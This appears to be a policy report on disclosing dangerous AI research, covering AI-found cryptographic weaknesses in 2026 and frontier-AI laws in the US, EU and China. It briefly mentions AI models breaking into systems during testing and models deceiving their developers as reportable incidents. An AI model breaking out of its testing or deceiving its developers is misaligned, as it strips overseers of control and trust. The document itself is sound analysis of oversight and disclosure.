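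The most useful recommendation is to have ordinary reviewers assess how thoroughly authors have considered the consequences of their work, and a different group with wider expertise decide whether the paper is too dangerous to publish in full. If describing the risks frankly could get a paper rejected, authors would learn to leave out the worst ones. A frank account could also guide attackers, so the Partnership on AI suggests showing reviewers the whole discussion and publishing a redacted version.

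Conferences have adopted parts of this. In 2025 NeurIPS used a checklist to ask authors about societal impacts and about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and it sent papers that raised concerns to separate ethics reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning required an impact statement, but it let authors use a stock sentence to say that none of the consequences needed highlighting. Two bolder ideas, risk levels like those used for biology laboratories and a national advisory board for AI research, don't seem to have become normal practice.

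A conference has little power over a dangerous paper, because many authors post their work online before the reviewers see it. Rejecting the paper then denies its authors some prestige but doesn't protect anyone. AI companies can also skip conferences. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that the tweet had over 39 million views within about a week. This result was harmless, but an employee could announce a dangerous one just as quickly.

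### Tighter rules at the companies

Companies can stop a paper before anyone outside sees it. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting to protect its competitive edge. The report cited seven current and former scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). If three people must all agree and each independently turns down one good paper in five, about half the good papers get through.

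Google published its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it without paying. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing those papers now. In Xu (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, two academics explain that a drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from the patent, while an AI company usually gains little by publishing.

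A six-month wait might improve safety if somebody used it to prepare defences, but the scientists described a commercial purpose. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they also said the company had held back results that showed Google's models performing worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding weak performance spares Google embarrassment but protects nobody else. A company can have a good reason to keep a rival's security flaw from the public for a while, but in that case it should tell the rival.

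The Partnership on AI warned in 2021 that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding research out of caution or to protect trade secrets. Staff could help them, but many at DeepMind in London have signed agreements not to disparage the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that dozens of employees joined a discussion of the clause. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause or would try. One employee thought its purpose was to intimidate people, which it can do even if Google never enforces it.

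Outside evaluators have had to negotiate what they can publish too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second idea seems reasonable, but the first might discourage other staff from speaking freely. Redactions are harder to agree on, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

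### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy may delay the spread of a method only briefly. Bostrom expects leaks and rediscovery to defeat it eventually, and he notes that anyone can now publish instantly and anonymously. If five other groups each have an independent 20% chance of finding a withheld method within a year, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A laboratory that withholds a method should therefore assume it has only months and start working on a defence immediately. Weights are easier to protect for longer, because a competitor who has the same idea still has to pay for the training.

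Keeping results secret also stops other scientists from correcting them. Xu reports on a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues, which covered all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies publish much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims. That is a fair standard for most research, but for a dangerous model it would mean releasing the hazard itself. Independent experts could instead check such a model inside the company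 and publish their conclusions without the details, provided the company doesn't edit what they write.

Secrecy does the most harm by concentrating power. A company that keeps its best methods and models to itself can use them to make further discoveries, while universities and smaller countries fall behind. Governments and voters also have to rely on what the company tells them. Howard Morland had a similar reason for publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were then thought to know.

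Publishing everything would reduce that power, but it would also arm people no government can deter. It is better for a company to keep few secrets, set a date when each one expires, and let someone outside the company challenge it. The company could also publish how many papers it blocked each year and how many of those it blocked for safety. If it blocked nearly all of them for commercial reasons, it could hardly cite public safety as the reason for its secrecy.

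## The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to publish about worrying weaknesses their AI models had found in cryptography. Anthropic published a theoretical attack that its models had found on some of the newest encryption. Separately, unreleased models at both companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. The companies reported those to the US government and kept the methods secret. Both sets of findings became public within three days of each other, which made them easy to confuse.

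### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over a network that anyone can listen to. Each person has a public key, which they can give to anybody, and a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message that only the private key can open. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* gives encrypted messaging apps, virtual private networks and secure websites as everyday uses.

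The security comes from mathematical operations that are easy to do and seem hard to undo, though nobody has proved that they are. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product could take impractically long. A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, could undo the operations behind most public-key encryption in use today, but nobody has built one that large.

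Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different problems, which cryptographers expect to be hard even for a quantum computer. The move to it began around 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

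In June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to quantum-resistant cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the most important systems have earlier deadlines: 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures. Waiting is risky because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later if they get a powerful enough quantum computer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, says adversaries are already doing this recording.

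### The lattice results that Anthropic published

In June, Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that its models had found an attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company gave advance copies to government and industry partners, then published the attack in July and alerted NIST's public mailing list at the same time. HAWK was still a candidate for standardization, so the models found the attack before many people could depend on the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there was hardly a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing new ones, unless AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on at once.

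The November results concerned standards that NIST had already adopted. ML-KEM, which protects the exchange of keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures, both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), citing The Information, reports that some of those cryptographers belonged to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which discussed the results that month at an invitation-only meeting at MIT.

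CIRG has 21 members from universities and industry, who serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break, tell the people affected and plan for the next one. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the panel but said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on CIRG's website about how it chooses cases or whether it has formal authority. Unlike an ethics committee in China, the panel seems unable to block work.

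On 30 November Anthropic published its papers and the panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found no practical threat to the current standards. The new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves too slow to be practical. Against the smallest versions of the standards, it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (a 302-digit number).

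The attack matters in the longer term because security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels in a different way. The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever endanger a real system.

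The panel still recommended continuing the switch, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. Organizations should choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. The panel also wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives. NIST had already chosen one backup, HQC, that does not depend on lattices.

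The panel also asked AI companies to report what they had tried to break, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each. This request deserves more attention than it got. Companies have little commercial reason to publish failed attacks, but such attacks are among the best evidence defenders can have about which scheme to trust.

This disclosure went well. Experts had two weeks with the results before they were published, and the experts' assessment came out the same day as the results. It was also a fairly easy case, because nobody could use the attack and Anthropic had chosen whom to consult.

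### The weaknesses in cryptography already in use

Much less is public about the other findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

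| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Whom the companies told first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What they published | The papers | That the weaknesses exist |
| Who has publicly assessed the danger | CIRG | US agencies, in consultation with the companies |
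| Remedy | Higher security levels and alternatives to lattices | Post-quantum standards |

The companies said they had not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. A later AIAIAI.FYI summary (2026) of a New York Times report dates Anthropic's finding to October and says OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the government and the companies had been discussing the problem since the summer, and that Google had also reported progress, though less. Both accounts can be true if the talks began with early progress and the main finding came later. VandeHei adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

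Telling the people who could fix the flaw before telling the public worked for HAWK, which had a small team of designers. But no single vendor can repair mathematics that banks, browsers and governments all use, and telling everyone who has to act would amount to publishing the flaw. Telling the government first was a reasonable substitute, because it can press thousands of organizations to switch algorithms without explaining exactly why.

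The substitute has drawbacks. The companies mention reporting only to the US government, though people in every country depend on the same mathematics. The NSA also has its own reasons to value a weakness that nobody else knows about. Its public call for organizations to switch is decent evidence that it isn't keeping this one secret, but outsiders have to trust its and the companies' descriptions of the danger. CIRG's assessment covered only the lattice results.

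### Four days of statements

On 2 December the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and CISA, the agency that protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattacks, issued a joint statement. They said that American companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use, but that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but a few years away.

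The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In its guidance, the agency listed several older methods to find and remove, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Matishak and Martin noted at the time that readers could not tell whether the warning concerned Anthropic's lattice papers or something else.

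PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies supported the call on 3 December. NIST (2026) said the same day that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organizations to switch to them faster, starting with their riskiest systems, and wanted cryptographers to re-evaluate some of their projections. NIST's reassurance was about the new standards, so it gave little indication of how long the older cryptography would last.

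The lack of detail left room for more alarming stories. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the agencies had. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of the earlier rumour to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were withholding important results. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their message on 5 December.

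By then the companies were ready to confirm that the weaknesses were separate from the lattice papers. It would have been useful to know this on 2 December. They also promised to add safeguards against people using their models to develop similar attacks, and to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The new deadline shows that companies that know the details have decided they cannot wait until 2030.

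Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, but hiding the dates is harder to justify. Publishing the dates might help a rival estimate how quickly it could get the same result, but without them outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources said the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei gave a similar account three days later, adding that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

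The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Moving one line of work to a small secure team needn't slow AI in general, so it is unclear whether the agency denies making any request or objects to how journalists described it. On 5 December the companies had mentioned neither a request nor a pause, but they did say that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

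So far the request has only been reported, and the NSA disputes the report. If it did happen, it was an informal arrangement between companies that want the government's goodwill and an agency that also breaks codes, and nobody outside could examine it.

### How the case differs from "easy nukes"

The US agencies faced a milder form of Szilard's dilemma in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. They had to give organizations a reason to replace their encryption, but in doing so they alerted every capable laboratory in the world that there was something to find. Staying silent was not much safer, because by the last weekend of November the Guardian had reported rumours about the companies' findings, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was publishing reassurances for its customers.

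In most other respects the cryptographic case was much less dangerous. Nobody could exploit these weaknesses with household materials, and the companies that found them thought a real attack would take a great deal of computing power. The discovery would probably count as a gray ball in Bostrom's terms, because forged signatures and exposed secrets could do enormous damage but seem unlikely to kill 15% of humanity or halve world output for a decade.

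Few organizations held the findings, which made restraint easier. If two organizations each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 19%, compared with 65% for ten organizations.

Above all, a defence already existed. Governments could point to finished standards, whereas the imaginary governments in Bostrom's example can do little except confiscate glass and batteries. Cryptographers had spent years developing those standards because they were worried about a kind of quantum computer that still doesn't exist. If nobody had thought of that threat, the companies might have had to report a weakness with no replacement ready. The world was lucky that the same defence worked against both dangers, but that luck depended on the earlier work, which is a good argument for funders to pay for defences before they know exactly which threat will arrive.

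The defence is incomplete because it cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded, and because its mathematics rests on unproved assumptions. The lattice results show that AI will test the replacement too, so CIRG's request for more varied standards looks like a modest, sensible precaution.

OpenAI reportedly reproduced Anthropic's result within about a month, which suggests that secrecy won't last. If OpenAI had no hint, a second laboratory with comparable models needed very little time. If it had heard that there was something to find, that hint was enough, and everyone now has the same hint. Less capable laboratories will take longer, but nobody knows by how much.

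### Should the companies stop looking?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, thinks slowing the research would be a mistake. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports caution about disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

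Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser the next day in defence of their own testing. Both companies want to continue that testing, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but she is right to oppose a complete halt. The weaknesses existed whether or not anyone looked for them, and without the testing, organizations would have had less reason to act quickly.

Her argument is weaker if adversaries depend on the companies' work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to make progress in cracking encryption. In that case, continuing the research might speed up adversaries more than defenders, especially since the companies are responsible for their own security. The 2026 break-ins by models under test are a reason to doubt that security.

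What researchers do after finding a weakness also matters. Defenders learn from the first result that they need to switch. Making the attack more efficient teaches them less, but it makes the research far more valuable to a thief. Some further work is still necessary because a government can't set sensible deadlines without a rough idea of the resources an attack would need.

How much restraint could achieve depends on how fast everyone else upgrades. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month there is a 5% chance that a hostile group obtains a usable attack, and that restraint at the leading companies halves it. Counting from the start of December 2026 to the end of each period:

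| An organization that finishes switching by | Chance the attack comes first, without restraint | With restraint |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027, the companies' own target | 30% | 16% |
| December 2030 | 92% | 71% |
| December 2035 | over 99% | 94% |

The monthly figures are invented, and the real risk would probably rise as models improve. In this example, though, restraint nearly halves the danger for an organization that switches within seven months and makes little difference to one that waits until 2035. A pause would therefore mostly postpone the danger unless organizations also switched faster.

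The best course is probably to keep testing widely used systems, give the results to a small team working on isolated computers, and limit work on making attacks more efficient until the most important systems have switched. The New York Times reports that the NSA requested something close to this. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the companies announced it and let a few cryptographers from outside the companies and the agency see the findings.

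## What governments can require

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic findings voluntarily. A law can also bind a company that would rather keep quiet, along with its domestic competitors. The mildest laws make developers publish what they are already doing, and the strictest would forbid a line of research. Nearly all the laws in force in late 2026 are mild, and they apply mainly when a company releases a model, although some research can do harm earlier, in the laboratory.

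### Transparency duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of chip in AI data centres, would take more than nine months to reach that total if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

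A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of their risk assessments, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers don't have to publish this report for a model that never leaves the company. However, the framework has to cover risks from internal use, and large developers send the state's emergency office a summary of those risks, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model that the public doesn't know about.

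Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is probably why OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

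New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds for computing and revenue, and it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version also leaves out "distilled" models, smaller ones that developers train to imitate a larger model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office will have the power to make rules, so New York could fix some gaps without passing another law.

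The university exemption matters less than it seems, because hardly any university could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Stanford's project on predicting toxic chemicals would be too small for either law to cover, even without the exemption. The thresholds will also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and its developer will have no obligations under either law.

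The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act covers models that providers place on the EU market, wherever the models were trained.

The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university could therefore build a model for designing poisons and use it for science without any duty under the Act. If the university then let anyone download the model, the first exemption might no longer apply, because other people would use it for other things, but the weights would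 already be public.

Companies also benefit from the exemption. The Act's preamble suggests that a model a company uses only for internal processes may stay outside the rules if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using a model to build its own successor would qualify. A legislature has good reasons not to supervise every experiment, but the exemption depends on the purpose of the research, and a model with a harmless purpose can still escape or help someone poison people.

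### Audits of safety promises

A company can publish an excellent framework and fail to follow it. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to make large frontier developers pay for an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers start in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers don't start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

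*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. This would help with a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. But it also rewards a company for promising little, because an auditor could give a clean report to a developer whose framework contains nothing useful about training.

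| Law | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Small dangerous models; public reports on unreleased models |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Academic research; distilled models |
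| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | Any outside standard for the audit |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Research-only models; most work before release |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, Illinois's top penalty for a single violation is 0.03% of that revenue, while the European maximum is 3%. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may therefore do more than the fines to make companies obey the American laws.

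Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers deploy their models everywhere. The federal government may still try to weaken them. In December 2025 President Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes one possible national standard, a draft House bill that provides for independent verification organizations. California also has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered officials to implement it faster.

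### Government access before release

Testing a model is more intrusive than reading its developer's report. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order sets no penalty for refusing and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order sets up the framework for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, has nearly the opposite worry, that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Both criticisms can be right, because a company may be legally free to refuse and still fear that an annoyed government could retaliate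 in other ways.

That fear soon had a basis. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details.

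A secret standard is a poor safeguard even if competent officials apply it. Other developers can't learn from Anthropic's case what they should fix, and voters can't tell whether the government acted to prevent harm or to gain leverage over a company. Some secrecy about the test questions is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who must take the test.

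Congress could make the tests compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. A daily fine is much harder to treat as a business expense. But a test just before release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

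### Export controls

Export controls can apply to research that never becomes a product. Under US rules, a company needs a licence to send certain software or technology abroad, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a broad control on model weights could limit who may work in a laboratory.

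Universities have an exemption for "fundamental research", but it covers only results that researchers intend to publish. This could discourage caution. If a professor finds a dangerous method and decides to withhold it, the method may lose the exemption, and discussing it with a foreign doctoral student could then require a licence. Regulators could fix this by extending the exemption to results that a university withholds for safety, if the university keeps them secure.

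Controls are much weaker after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw models because customers reached them through servers that somebody could switch off.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to serve foreign users through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final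 list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. The draft seems better suited to keeping valuable technology in China, because a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through an app. Neither country's export controls would stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model in its own country.

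### Bans on lines of research

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

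The American bill contains three separate restrictions:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the two definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- A pause on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department.
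- A ban on systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill would restrict research more than any of the laws above, because it would ban developing, possessing and funding a forbidden system, as well as using it inside a company.

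In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win Republican votes. METR, the research organization that had investigated the July break-in, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

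### Definition, enforcement and free speech

The definitions are the weakest part of the bill. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best expert in each field, and whether the ban applies to models people already use depends on which is meant. The sponsors' summary set the threshold at matching or exceeding people "across a broad range" of tasks, which is easier than beating them in most.

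Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. The bill defines a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw existing systems. Reason is a libertarian magazine with other reasons to dislike the bill, but this objection is sound.

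Some safety researchers train small models to deceive so that they can study how to detect deception. Taken literally, a ban on possessing any system that can deceive people would make this work illegal too, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A cautious university would probably stop the research unless the department granted a clear exception.

Legislators who wanted a narrow ban on self-improvement would have to draw a line somewhere between an engineer asking a model to fix a program and a model training its successor alone. They might do better to prohibit specific acts. For example, they could forbid a company to let an AI system start a large training run, or change its own safeguards, without approval from a named person, and an inspector could check the records for that approval. This rule would address only part of Casar's concern, because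 a company could approve every step and still move much too fast.

The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban on precursors. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, but it needs a data centre that officials can find. Traits such as deception show up only in tests, which a developer might decline to run if a bad result could send its staff to prison. A law can reduce this problem by protecting developers who test promptly and report what they find.

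Limits on publication may be unconstitutional in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which people can read to learn how a program works. Weights, however, are billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models with downloadable weights.

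In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The court order delayed publication but did not keep the information secret. An older case about film censorship suggests that a fairer system would need a quick decision, prompt access to a court, and a rule that the censor must prove the case. Those conditions could work for a proposed release of model weights, but they are harder to meet for a scientific idea, since explaining in court why it is dangerous may reveal it.

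US courts protect publishing more clearly than experimenting, so a limit on large training runs is less likely to be struck down than a limit on papers. Limiting training runs is also better policy, because it stops the most dangerous work of the biggest developers while leaving a graduate student free to write about that work.

### Why national rules cannot stop a race between states

If Congress passed a perfect ban, American companies would stop, but a foreign government that wanted superintelligence would have even more to gain by continuing. Bostrom would class this race as a Type-2a vulnerability. President Trump described the incentive in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

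An invented example shows how the incentives work. Two states each count a global disaster as a loss of 100 points. Having the lead in AI is worth 12 points and falling behind costs 12. The chance of disaster is 20% if both race, 12% if one does and 2% if neither does. Each state then expects the following score:

| A state's own choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
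| Hold back | −2 | −24 |
| Race | 0 | −20 |

Each state scores better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with −20 instead of the −2 they would get if both held back. A state that holds back alone scores −24. Its restraint still lowers the risk to the world from 20% to 12%, which is a real argument for a national ban, but it is hard to persuade a government to accept the worst outcome in the table for itself.

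An agreement changes the choice if each side can detect cheating. Suppose that discovery of a secret programme sends both states back to racing. A state that cheats then scores 0 if undetected and −20 if caught, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 10%. If leaders believe the risks of disaster are only a tenth as large, however, that threshold rises to about 86%. Governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as inspectors' ability to detect cheating at data centres.

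### An agreement to limit training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops work toward superintelligence until developers can build it safely. People could keep using existing AI applications. The main provisions are these:

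1. Countries locate their AI chips and put every cluster with more computing power than about 16 H100s into registered facilities that inspectors can monitor.
2. Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers declare smaller but still substantial runs, and inspectors check what the chips are doing.
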